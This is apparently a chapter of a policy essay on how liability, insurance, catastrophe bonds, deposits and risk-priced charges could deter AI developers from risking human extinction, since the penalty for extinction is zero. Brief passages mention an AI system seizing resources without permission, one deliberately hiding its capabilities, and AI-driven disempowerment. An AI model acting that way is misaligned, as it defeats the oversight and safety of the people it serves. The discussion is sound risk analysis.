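Officials need some way of making that decision. Broome agrees that a project could be right even though it kills someone, for example if it spares millions great suffering. He also denies that life is infinitely valuable. If no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, he says, nobody would conclude that a day's fine weather has infinite value. Roses are a bad way to measure large losses, and he thinks money is a bad way to measure death. Even if he is right, a company deciding whether to buy a $3 million safety measure has to compare the cost with something. If the law set an infinite charge for a death, it would forbid every activity with any chance of killing someone.

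Human extinction differs from Broome's examples because we know that everyone would be a victim. We don't know whether the catastrophe will happen, and at low probabilities it most likely won't. A price for the risk therefore doesn't depend on people not knowing who would die. Broome's other point still holds: if the catastrophe did happen, the earlier payment would not have made up for it.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

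A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to the risk, but most people exposed to a catastrophic risk from AI have not. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks when someone may violate other people's rights without their prior consent, provided that compensation follows. In his view, full compensation leaves the victims no worse off than if the act had never happened. If nobody could pay that much for an injury, a rule that allows the injury only with full compensation in effect forbids it.

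Nozick would also prohibit some injuries that money could make up for, because of the fear they cause. Suppose a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would probably spend the month in dread, and if he didn't break your arm, you would get nothing for that dread. A system that allowed such attacks would frighten many people who were never attacked, and nobody would compensate them.

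Nozick finds it harder to deal with acts that only risk an injury. Society could ban them, allow them if the people harmed receive compensation, or allow them if everyone exposed to the risk receives it. Money can't compensate the dead, so he suggests that when the risk is death, paying everyone exposed might be the next best choice, though he expects this to be enormously cumbersome.

Alternatively, people could sell the right to any payment due after their death and enjoy the money while alive. Friedman later suggested something similar. Arlen notes that people cannot currently sell such claims and doubts that a market in them is feasible. A claim to payment for extinction would be as worthless as the bet Bostrom describes.

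Even if everyone received a payment, they would not have consented to the risk. Nozick points out that people negotiating beforehand could hold out for a share of the benefits, whereas compensation after the fact only covers their loss. But nobody can negotiate with eight billion people, and judging by the airport survey, some would refuse any offer. If everyone had a veto, the law would have to forbid trains and mines as well as AI.

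The legal philosopher Charles Fried argues that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each person gains the freedom to impose similar risks in return. This seems reasonable for driving but fits frontier AI badly, because a few companies create the risk and most of the people exposed to it impose no comparable risk in return. They may benefit from better medicine or cheaper services, but someone who wants none of these faces the same risk. Nozick raises a similar problem about children, who may die before they have had any comparable benefit.

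Nozick also observes that a railway may be as dangerous to passersby as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. Society allows the railway because it is useful. Someone therefore has to judge whether an activity is worth its risks, and a company's willingness to pay for them doesn't settle the question. In practice, a legislature usually decides for everyone. Its permission is weaker than each person's consent, but societies already rely on it for aviation and nuclear power. These arguments concern whether the company may impose the risk. Even if it may not, having to pay could still discourage it from doing so.

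### Paying without repairing

Courts sometimes award damages for lost enjoyment of life to people whose brain injuries are too severe for them to be aware of the loss. The money does not improve the victim's experience. Goodin explains these awards as a deterrent, on the principle that "it should not be cheaper to kill than to maim".

D'Antoni and Tabbach find that who receives the money can affect deterrence when either the injurer or the victim could prevent the accident. The conventional view, they say, is that the recipient makes no difference as long as the injurer pays. In their example, the injurer can prevent a fatal accident for 20 and the victim can prevent it for 40. If the victim dies, the injurer owes the heirs 100.

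The injurer should take the precaution, since it would cost the injurer less. But because damages would be useless to a dead victim, the victim has a strong reason to spend the 40, and an injurer who expects this may spend nothing. They may also each rely on the other to take care, and then the victim dies. D'Antoni and Tabbach show that raising damages makes the injurer more likely to be the one who takes care, even though the victim still receives nothing.

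This exception probably matters less for the largest AI catastrophes, which ordinary people can do almost nothing to prevent. It could matter for smaller ones. Hospitals and power companies, for instance, can protect their own systems, and a developer that expects them to do so might spend less on safety.

Irreparable losses do affect how large the payment should be. Suppose a company exposes a million people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The expected harm is ten deaths, or $142 million at the official value of $14.2 million per life. If courts awarded each victim's family $3 million, the company would expect to pay $30 million, so it would refuse to spend $50 million on a precaution that eliminated the risk.

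Arlen argues that damages should equal the payment people would have required to accept the risk, divided by the expected number of accidents. For deaths, that is the value of a statistical life, $14.2 million. If this is more than the family should receive, the state can take the rest. The company would then have the right incentive to prevent deaths, provided it expects to be able to pay that amount for each one. No comparable figure exists for lost self-government, because there is no job in which people accept a small risk of it for higher wages.

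## Working out how much deterrence is left when the payer cannot pay

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause can still lose its assets, which gives it some reason to be careful. Human extinction would remove even this reason, because no court would be left to take the assets.

### When the harm is larger than the company's assets

The standard model of a payer with too little money comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. It adds the injurer's assets, *y*, to the usual algebra of care (*x*), accident probability (*p(x)*) and harm (*h*). The best level of care for society still makes *x + p(x)h* as small as possible, but nobody can collect more than *y* from the injurer. When *y* is smaller than *h*, an injurer under strict liability therefore chooses the level of care that minimises

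*x + p(x)y*.

In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that would bring a $30,000 judgment.

*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) compares the level of care that is best for society with the level the injurer chooses. Let *p′(x)* be the change in the accident probability from one more dollar of care, which is negative because care makes accidents less likely. Society does best when *1 + p′(x)h = 0*, where the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar. The injurer stops at *1 + p′(x)y = 0*, where the last dollar reduces the expected loss of its own assets by one dollar. Since *y* is smaller than *h*, the injurer stops sooner.

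Take again a company whose activity has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and suppose that every $3 million it spends on care halves that chance. The best amount to spend is then about $3.6 million, which leaves a 0.43% chance of an accident. The table shows how much the company would spend on care depending on how much money it has to lose, assuming the court also sets the standard of due care under negligence at $3.6 million.

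| Company's assets | Care under strict liability | Chance of accident under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | None | 1% | None |
| $400 million | None | 1% | $3.6 million |
| $600 million | $1.4 million | 0.72% | $3.6 million |
| $800 million | $2.7 million | 0.54% | $3.6 million |
| $1 billion or more | $3.6 million | 0.43% | $3.6 million |

Shavell proves the general pattern as Proposition 1. Under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and above some threshold their care rises with their assets. Under negligence, injurers with few assets ignore the standard of care, but they start to meet it at a lower level of wealth than under strict liability, when their assets are still worth less than the harm they might cause.

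Negligence deters better because an injurer who takes due care isn't liable at all, whereas under strict liability due care only makes liability less likely. If the company with $400 million spent $3.6 million on care under strict liability, its expected loss would fall from $4 million to about $1.7 million, so it would save less than it spent. Under negligence, the same spending would reduce its expected loss to zero, saving $4 million and making the care worth the cost.

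In this example the switch comes at about $360 million, or a little over a third of the harm. A million deaths would cost $14.2 trillion at the official US value of a statistical life, and no AI developer could pay a third of that. Changing the liability rule therefore helps when the shortfall is moderate but does little for the largest disasters.

A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause is also more likely to take up a dangerous activity at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The company with $400 million would expect to lose $4 million under strict liability if it took no care, so it would go ahead with an activity that earned $6 million, even though the expected harm to other people is $10 million.

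Shavell assumes that taking care requires effort but doesn't use up the injurer's money. AI companies mostly have to buy safety, and Miceli and Segerson show that spending money on care changes the result slightly. Victims can't collect a dollar the company has already spent on care, so the company gets a discount on care equal to the probability of the accident. If an accident is likely, the discount can be large enough to make a company with limited assets spend more than the optimal amount. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the discount is one cent on the dollar and makes almost no difference.

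### What happened in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely observe how much care real companies take, so *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) tested the theory on students at the University of Jena in Germany. Participants first earned their starting money by adding up numbers. Each potential injurer then had 40 tokens and decided, up to five times a round, whether to pay one token to reduce the chance of an accident in that period from 5% to 1%. An accident would take all of another participant's money. Students learned only at the end of each of the two rounds whether they had been the injurer or the victim.

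Angelova and colleagues compared no liability, strict liability and negligence. In half the sessions the victim had 30 tokens, which the injurer could always repay. In the other half the victim had 50 tokens, which the injurer could never repay in full.

| Rule | Care when the injurer could repay everything | Care when the injurer could not |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |
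| Negligence | 69% | 72% |

The percentages are the average shares of decisions in which participants paid for safety. Liability clearly increased care, and the two liability rules did not differ significantly in their effect. Being unable to repay the victim in full also made no significant difference.

Insolvency can still weaken deterrence. Shavell's model predicts the same result for these numbers, because an injurer who could not repay 50 tokens still had at least 35 to lose. Reducing the risk by four percentage points therefore saved at least 1.4 tokens on average and cost only one. Under strict liability, the model predicts that people stop paying for safety only when they have fewer than 25 tokens to lose, and no injurer in the experiment had so little. The injurers could also cover at least 70% of the 50-token loss, while an AI company liable for a million deaths might cover one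 or two percent.

The sessions without liability are more relevant to extinction, because injurers there had nothing to lose from an accident. Participants still paid for safety about half the time, although the theory predicts that nobody would. Those who described themselves as more selfish paid less often, and liability seems to have worked mainly by changing their behaviour. People may take some care because they don't want to hurt anyone. But the precaution cost the students only a fortieth of their money, and they had no competitors who would gain from their caution.

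### Why the penalty for extinction is zero

Let *q* be the chance that someone is able to claim and enforce damages after the disaster. The company's expected penalty is then

*p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)*.

In ordinary insolvency, *q* can be close to one, so the company expects to lose about *y*. This penalty is capped but still positive. After extinction, *q* is zero, so the expected penalty is zero however large *y* is.

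Suppose a company could pay $200 billion in damages and each disaster in the table has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each death counts as $14.2 million.

| Disaster | Expected harm | Company's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | $1.42 million | $1.42 million |
| 1 million deaths | $1.42 billion | $20 million |
| 10 million deaths | $14.2 billion | $20 million |
| Extinction (8.2 billion deaths) | $11.6 trillion | $0 |

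For 1,000 deaths, the company bears the full expected harm. For a million deaths it bears about 1.4%, and another nine million deaths add nothing to what it pays. If the company's assets doubled, the penalty for a million deaths would double to $40 million, but the penalty for extinction would still be zero. Making AI companies richer, or making their rivals share the liability, therefore partly solves the problem of insolvency but does not help with extinction.

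A collapse might leave a small chance of enforcement, perhaps in a country that escaped the worst damage. If that chance, *q*, were 1% and the company could still pay $200 billion, its expected penalty would be $200,000.

The gap also affects how a company divides its safety budget. Suppose a company could spend $10 million to eliminate either the risk of a million deaths or the risk of extinction. The threat of damages makes the first project worth $20 million to the company and the second worth nothing. A company that considered only liability would even accept a design change that removed the risk of a million deaths and doubled the risk of extinction.

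If the same precaution reduces the risk of extinction and the risk of a disaster the company could pay for, the company may adopt it to avoid the smaller disaster and make extinction less likely as a side effect. This could be important, since better control over a model's behaviour would presumably help prevent accidents of many sizes. But the company would still stop spending on precautions once further spending no longer saved it money on the disasters it could pay for.

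### How many deaths Anthropic could pay for

Anthropic's market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At $14.2 million per death, that would cover about 123,000 deaths, equal to about 12% of a million deaths and 0.0015% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Shared equally among everyone alive, it would come to about $213 per person.

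Victims could collect far less than the company's market value, because that value largely reflects expected future profits, which such a disaster would wipe out. Share prices also move a great deal without any disaster. Shortly before noon on the first day, the company was worth $2.01 trillion. By the close it had lost about $260 billion, which would have been enough to compensate for 18,000 deaths.

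The other claims on Anthropic's money are also large. At the time of the listing, it had $6.2 billion of debt and $900 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the following 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). The company warns in its filing that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements and force it to repay debts early (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A very large judgment could trigger such defaults, and other creditors would then be demanding repayment while the victims were trying to collect.

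Cash is a better guide to what victims could get. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Anthropic had $131 billion when it filed to go public, and it then sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, raising roughly $79 billion before fees. That $210 billion total would cover about 14,800 deaths if the company had spent none of it since and no other creditor took a share.

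Firms may also be able to structure themselves in ways that shield their assets from liability, as Miceli and Segerson point out. An AI company might, for example, place a risky project in a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts sometimes hold the parent company liable anyway, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Shavell lists this among the possible remedies.

Market value exaggerates what victims could collect, but it may be a fair measure of what the owners have to lose, because shareholders of a company bankrupted by a judgment lose its future profits as well as its cash. Anthropic's shareholders could have $1.75 trillion at stake even if the victims received only a tenth of that. On this more generous measure, the threat of damages grows with the death toll up to about 123,000 deaths, after which further deaths add nothing to the owners' losses.

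### The $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), insurance researcher Cristian Trout considered which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, the limit of commercial insurance. The largest technology companies could easily survive it, but Trout thought many startups would probably go bankrupt, leaving their victims with only part of what they were owed. Elon Musk's xAI seemed safer than the other startups because Musk was worth about $374 billion and the company controlled a large supercomputer.

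The valuations behind this assessment are out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and OpenAI at $300 billion, and thought both might have to raise more money from investors to survive the $20 billion judgment. Anthropic was worth about 29 times Trout's figure at the end of its first trading day, and the cash it held before the share sale would cover the judgment more than six times over, so it now passes the test. Smaller developers may well still fail it, and passing shows only that a company could pay for about 1,400 deaths.

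Trout had expected to find that insolvency was the industry's main problem, as both Trout and Gabriel Weil had argued before, and was surprised to conclude that it was not. The article gives more weight to four other pressures on AI companies:

- They are racing for market share, which favours spending on capabilities over safety.
- Safety research has high upfront costs, and competitors share in the benefits.
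- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of the whole industry, so each company bears only part of that cost.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

Trout argues that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Shavell's model counts only the money that injurers have now, but Trout objects that people running a company also care about future profits, the privileges they would lose in a bankruptcy, and things other than money.

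The argument is persuasive for accidents that a rich company can pay for. It applies less to extinction, where no company could compensate for any of the harm. It also raises a doubt about liability in general. If executives would hardly notice having another $80 billion at stake, that may be because they don't expect the accident to happen, in which case damages of any size would do little to deter them.

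### Why liability insurance does not fill the gap

In ordinary cases, insurance can restore some of the deterrence that is lost when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause. The company pays for its expected harm through the premium, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how companies adopt safer practices to lower their premiums. A company with only $200 million that buys a $1 billion policy has to consider the whole $1 billion, as long as the premium depends on how careful it is.

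Companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against all of it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. An injurer who strongly dislikes risk might buy the policy anyway, but Shavell shows that one who cares only about average gains and losses would buy no insurance.

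The effect of compulsory insurance on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If it can, and sets the premium accordingly, the company takes the best level of care. If it can't, a fully insured company in Shavell's model takes no care at all, which is worse than leaving it uninsured with its own assets at risk. In his example, a utility worth $200 million has to carry a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. It might then cut back on staff training, because training would not lower its premium and the insurer would pay for any accident.

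Even an insurer that could observe everything would have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction. A fair premium is the probability of a claim times the payout. If an insurer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of paying out $20 billion, the fair premium is $2 million a year. The fair premium for the same policy against extinction is zero, because no one would be left to claim and the insurer would not exist. An insurer could therefore promise a quadrillion dollars without setting any money aside. Competition would lower the price to roughly the cost of the paperwork, and developers could comply with a law requiring extinction cover by buying a cheap certificate.

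The insurer would also have no financial reason to inspect the company or insist on precautions. Insurers recover the cost of these measures through smaller claims. The same is true of permanent disempowerment if nobody could make the insurer pay.

Insurers already hesitate to cover large AI losses that society would survive. EconoFact attributes this to a lack of reliable data and a fear of extremely high costs. Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion settlement, equal to the official value of about 106 lives. Better data and larger reserves could help insurers cover survivable disasters, but they would not let them price extinction cover, because the insurer would never pay a claim.

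Trout agrees that literally existential risks are commercially uninsurable, but expects insurance against smaller catastrophes to reduce existential risks too, to the extent that the two are correlated. An insurer facing a possible $20 billion claim might insist on stronger controls that also make extinction less likely. This helps less when the causes differ. For example, a policy that leads a developer to test for software failures may do little about a system that deliberately hides what it can do.

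Some of Shavell's other remedies for insolvency, such as a minimum level of assets, liability for parent companies and a prison sentence after the accident, would not deter extinction because someone has to enforce them afterwards. Safety regulation can work because officials enforce it beforehand. But Shavell notes that it shares negligence's activity-level problem, since companies that follow the rules pay nothing for the remaining risk. Bonds, deposits and prepaid fees allow money to be collected before a catastrophe.

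### Whether developers' own survival is enough

People who build AI would die in an extinction along with their families, which gives them a reason to prevent it that doesn't depend on any court. A company can therefore have an incentive to be careful even when the penalty is zero.

The incentive can be large. Suppose Anthropic's decision-makers count the company's $1.75 trillion market value as a loss and add the lives of 10,000 employees and relatives at $14.2 million each, for a total of about $1.9 trillion. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the company's private expected loss is about $190 million. That is more than nine times the $20 million expected penalty for a company able to pay $200 billion that faced an equally likely disaster that killed a million people. A company that reasoned this way would spend $100 million to remove the risk.

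But the company would refuse to spend $1 billion. At the same probability, the expected loss to everyone is $11.6 trillion, about 60,000 times the company's. (Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the world's population is reasonable here only because the risk to each person is small.) A company acting only to preserve itself would therefore be justified in spending up to $190 million, and would ignore almost all of the expected harm.

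The comparison can be even more lopsided for an individual. Avoiding a 1 in 10,000 risk of death is worth $1,420 at the official rate, or $14,200 to an executive who values survival ten times as highly. If launching a model would earn that executive $1 million, self-preservation alone would not prevent the launch, though concern for other people might.

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives a similar example. Someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model so far thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage their career. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but not enough to give up so much for a 1% change in its prospects. The paper adds that in many scenarios the harm would take decades to arrive, and people usually care less about strangers in the future than about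 themselves now.

Competition weakens the incentive further. If a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, holding back removes only a tenth of the risk. The $190 million private benefit of holding back shrinks to $19 million, while the developer still gives up all the profits. Every developer can reason the same way, so together they may create a risk that none of them would have chosen alone.

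Some people at AI companies already believe the risk to their own lives is large. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about much more capable successors that AI systems help build. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that commercial pressure is one reason they keep developing it.

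Developers can rationally continue despite some risk of dying. If death counts as zero, accepting a 10% chance of it makes sense for someone whose life would be at least 11% better in the futures where AI goes well. Some developers may expect great wealth or cures for diseases, and others may think their own work makes the outcome safer. At a 50% chance of death, self-preservation becomes a much stronger reason to stop. This motive therefore deters developers most when they agree that the danger is high, and least when a risk is small enough to accept personally but the expected harm across everyone exposed is very large.

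Deterrence also depends on what developers believe. If several companies judge the same danger differently, the most optimistic one is the most likely to go ahead, and it may be optimistic because it underestimates the danger. Anthropic says in its filing that it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and warns that this could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes). It also warns that models may improve faster than it can develop the safety measures they need (Mills).

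Self-preservation probably does least to prevent permanent disempowerment. The people in charge of a company might expect to keep their power when everyone else loses theirs, or at least to live comfortably under whoever has it. They would then have much less to fear from disempowerment than from extinction, and the people they had disempowered could not make them pay compensation.

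## Choosing a way to collect the money in advance

Suppose a developer is about to train a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction. The developer could cut that chance to 1 in 2,000 by spending $50 million on safety. Suppose also that the people in charge consider only the company's money and ignore their own wish to survive, so only the payment scheme can give them a reason to spend the $50 million.

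A government decides to put $1 billion at stake. This is far less than the expected harm, but a round figure makes the schemes easier to compare.

| Scheme | How it works | Cost to the developer without the precaution | Cost with the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy after the event | Each surviving developer pays up to $1 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refundable bond | The developer deposits $1 billion for a year and gets it back if nothing happens | $40 million in financing | $40 million in financing | $0 |
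| Catastrophe bond | Investors deposit $1 billion and lose it if the catastrophe happens | Set-up costs | Set-up costs | $0 |
| Flat fee | The developer pays $1 billion and never gets it back | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Risk-priced charge | The developer pays $1 million for each one-in-a-million chance of extinction and never gets it back | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

The precaution pays for itself only under the risk-priced charge, where it saves ten times what it costs. The refundable bond and the flat fee also collect money in advance, so collecting in advance is not enough. The government also has to keep the money, and the amount has to fall when the risk falls.

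### A levy after the accident

The American nuclear industry has a levy on surviving firms. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear site must carry $500 million of commercial liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute equally, whoever caused it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). They pay up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge, which brings the total available to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether anyone pays the rest.

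These contributions are known as retrospective premiums and, unlike ordinary premiums, fall due after an accident. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, this second layer contains about $15 billion. But the reactor owners still have that money, because no accident has cost more than the first layer could cover. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to more claims than any other, cost the insurers about $71 million. If a larger accident triggered the levy, owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

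Even for an accident that society survives, sharing the cost equally weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose the owner of one reactor could reduce the chance of a worst-case accident by 1 in 2,000. The owner's expected contribution would fall by $79,000 and the whole industry's by $7.5 million, so nearly all the benefit would go to other companies.

On the other hand, a shared bill gives companies a reason to watch one another. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and regulator, which led to the chief executive's firing. Trout attributes the institute's success to peer pressure, the industry's shared dependence on public trust and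 the constant threat of tighter regulation, so the shared bill may have had little to do with it.

Extinction would leave no companies to pay a levy, so the developer in the example saves nothing by buying the precaution.

### A deposit that the developer gets back

A refundable bond solves part of the judgment-proof problem because the government already holds the money when the harm occurs. If a developer's model caused a disaster that society survived, the victims could collect the $1 billion deposit even if the company had no other assets.

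The deposit costs the developer much less than $1 billion. If the developer borrows the money at 8% and the government pays 4% interest on the deposit, the developer loses $40 million over the year and gets the $1 billion back. A careless developer pays the same $40 million as a careful one, so the precaution saves nothing. Lenders would have no reason to charge the careless developer more, because they could not spend the repayment if the model caused extinction.

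The developer would forfeit its deposit if humanity went extinct, but it would have no use for the money by then. Even if the developer counted the deposit as a loss, the precaution would lower its expected loss by only $500,000 (half of one-thousandth of $1 billion), a hundredth of what the precaution costs.

Waiting to see whether the model turned out to be safe would not help much, because a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that the developer was careful. A developer that skipped the precaution would still have a 99.9% chance of getting its deposit back, compared with 99.95% for one that took it.

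The bond works much better if the refund depends on demonstrated safety. Suppose the government returns $500 million only if the developer shows it has cut the risk to 1 in 2,000, and keeps the other $500 million in any case. The precaution then saves the developer $500 million, as it does under the risk-priced charge. The bond has effectively become such a charge, since the developer makes a nonrefundable payment for whatever risk remains. This arrangement also gives the developer, which knows most about its own system, a reason to produce evidence of safety.

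The government could instead require the developer to own at least $1 billion in assets, without taking any of it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares such a rule with compulsory insurance. An asset requirement keeps out people who would take little care because they have little to lose. Unlike compulsory insurance, it never makes the people it lets in less careful, but it also keeps out some people with few assets whose activity would be worth its risks. For extinction, an asset requirement fails for the same reason as a deposit.

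### What an insurance rule did in Texas

For ordinary losses, a well-designed bonding rule can make a large difference. Oil and gas drillers can pollute groundwater, and they may leave behind unplugged "orphan" wells when they go out of business. A small driller can avoid much of the cost by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the premiums on each company's finances and safety record. Although the Texas rule is called a bond requirement, it worked more like a charge based on risk than a refundable deposit.

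Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects. The rule came into force in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it renewed its annual licence during the following 12 months. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose to delay. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies already subject to the rule with that of similar companies not yet subject to it.

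Boomhower also compared small drillers, which had the most to gain from bankruptcy, with large ones that could pay for their own damage. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* compares Texas with neighbouring Louisiana to check whether a change in the wider oil industry had caused the results.

| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry in the year the rule took effect | Rose from about 10% to 16% |
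| Oil and gas output of the smallest 80% of companies | Fell by about 5% |
| Orphan wells for each lease that a departing company had operated | Fell from about 0.08 to 0.025 |
| Violations of water protection rules | Fell by nearly a quarter |
| Well blowouts for each active drilling rig | Fell by 69%, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana |

Departures rose by about 10 percentage points among the smallest companies and hardly at all among the largest. The companies with the worst environmental records left, and larger companies that mostly followed the rules took over much of their production. The result for blowouts is less certain than the others because Boomhower had only statewide counts and could not link blowouts to companies.

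Rules like this can still fail if the sums are too small. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging orphan wells in 11 of the 13 American states it studied. Companies can also pass their obligations to someone poorer. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* found that wells earning little money were especially likely to move to companies with lower revenue, and that transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. A charge on each training run would be harder for an AI developer to avoid by using a poor subsidiary, because someone would have to pay before the run began.

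The Texas result depends on conditions that would not hold for extinction. Insurers there had to pay when a driller could not, so they had a reason to find out which drillers were dangerous and charge them more. They also had many violations and abandoned wells to learn from. An insurer covering extinction would have neither the incentive nor the data. The study is good evidence that companies respond to a price on risk, but for extinction, someone other than an insurer would have to set that price.

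### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of very large losses, such as those from hurricanes. Investors put up money and receive a high rate of interest. If the disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the insurer's losses.

In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose doing the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and pay the investors a regular sum called a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence.

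The proposal would also reward safety. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on its score in a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. The index would draw on the work of existing evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and developers would have to accept outside audits and publish information about their risks.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because nobody knows the true risk, investors would want to earn well above that, so the coupon would be 10% to 14% of the money they put up (the 2% plus another four to six times 2%). If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral.

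At the official American value of $14.2 million per life, that collateral would compensate for about 25 to 35 deaths. Reti and Weil regard it as a starting point, comparable to a medium-sized bond for natural disasters, and think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. That would compensate for a few hundred deaths.

The parties also have to agree in advance what event releases the money. Reti and Weil consider three triggers:

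- a court award of damages, which is accurate but slow;
- a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, which is fast but may not reliably indicate a catastrophe;
- total AI losses across the industry above a set level, which avoids disputes about who was responsible but spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all of them.

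One proposal is to combine triggers, for instance by setting money aside as soon as a technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court has confirmed liability.

None of these triggers would matter after human extinction. Nobody would receive the collateral, and investors would be no worse off for having promised it. An investor interested only in money would therefore demand almost no extra interest for taking on the risk of extinction, whether it was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, so the catastrophe bond in the table costs the developer little and gives it no reason to buy the precaution.

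For the same reason, demand for the bonds could not serve as a warning about extinction. Reti and Weil point out that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this might mean that an AI catastrophe was more likely than developers or regulators had assumed. That inference is sensible for bonds that cover survivable disasters. But strong demand would not be evidence that the risk of extinction was low, because investors have no financial reason to consider that risk.

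Reti and Weil expect the safety surcharge in their scheme to make extinction less likely as well. Suppose the $50 million precaution also halved the chance of the smaller disasters that the bond covers. The investors' expected loss would fall from 2% to 1%, and the coupon would halve. A developer paying $10 million a year would save $5 million a year, so the precaution would pay for itself in ten years. If the precaution reduced only the risk of extinction, the developer would save nothing unless the index counted the precaution directly.

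An index could be designed to do that, but the surcharge would then have to be compulsory. Investors would accept a bond without the surcharge, because it would compensate them for a loss that could never leave them poorer than anyone else. Making the surcharge compulsory would effectively turn the scheme into a risk-priced charge on developers, with the money going to investors.

*AI Risk Bonds*, by Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), proposes using investors in a similar way for existing AI systems, with bonds that have higher yields when a system is riskier or less predictable. It deliberately excludes existential threats, and this kind of bond seems to work best for less extreme risks.

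### Flat fees

A flat fee can discourage a dangerous activity without making it safer. If the developer in the example expected to earn $800 million from its model, a $1 billion fee would stop the project and remove the whole risk. If it expected to earn $3 billion, it would pay the fee and go ahead, but would still have no reason to spend $50 million on safety.

That may be good enough if nothing the developer does affects the risk. Shavell gives an example in which an activity has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and the rest would gain 15. Since the expected harm is 10, only those who would gain 15 should take part. If people must pay 10 for full insurance before taking part, only that group will do so, provided they can afford it.

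When care does reduce the risk, a flat fee can drive out careful developers while careless ones stay in business. Suppose two developers would each earn $1.03 billion before paying for safety or the fee. The careful one spends $50 million on the precaution, so it would lose $20 million after paying a $1 billion fee. The careless one skips the precaution, pays the fee and keeps $30 million. Under the risk-priced charge, the careful developer would pay $500 million and keep $480 million, while the careless one would still keep $30 million.

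The nuclear industry has also had a fee of this type. The US government charged reactor operators an indemnity fee for promising to cover some of the damage from an accident beyond their own insurance. Under one of the rates in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, an operator pays $6 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat that its licence allows the reactor to produce, with a minimum of $100. The operator of a large reactor licensed for three million kilowatts would pay $18,000 a year, even if it doubled its spending on safety. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the only precaution such a fee could encourage was building a less powerful reactor.

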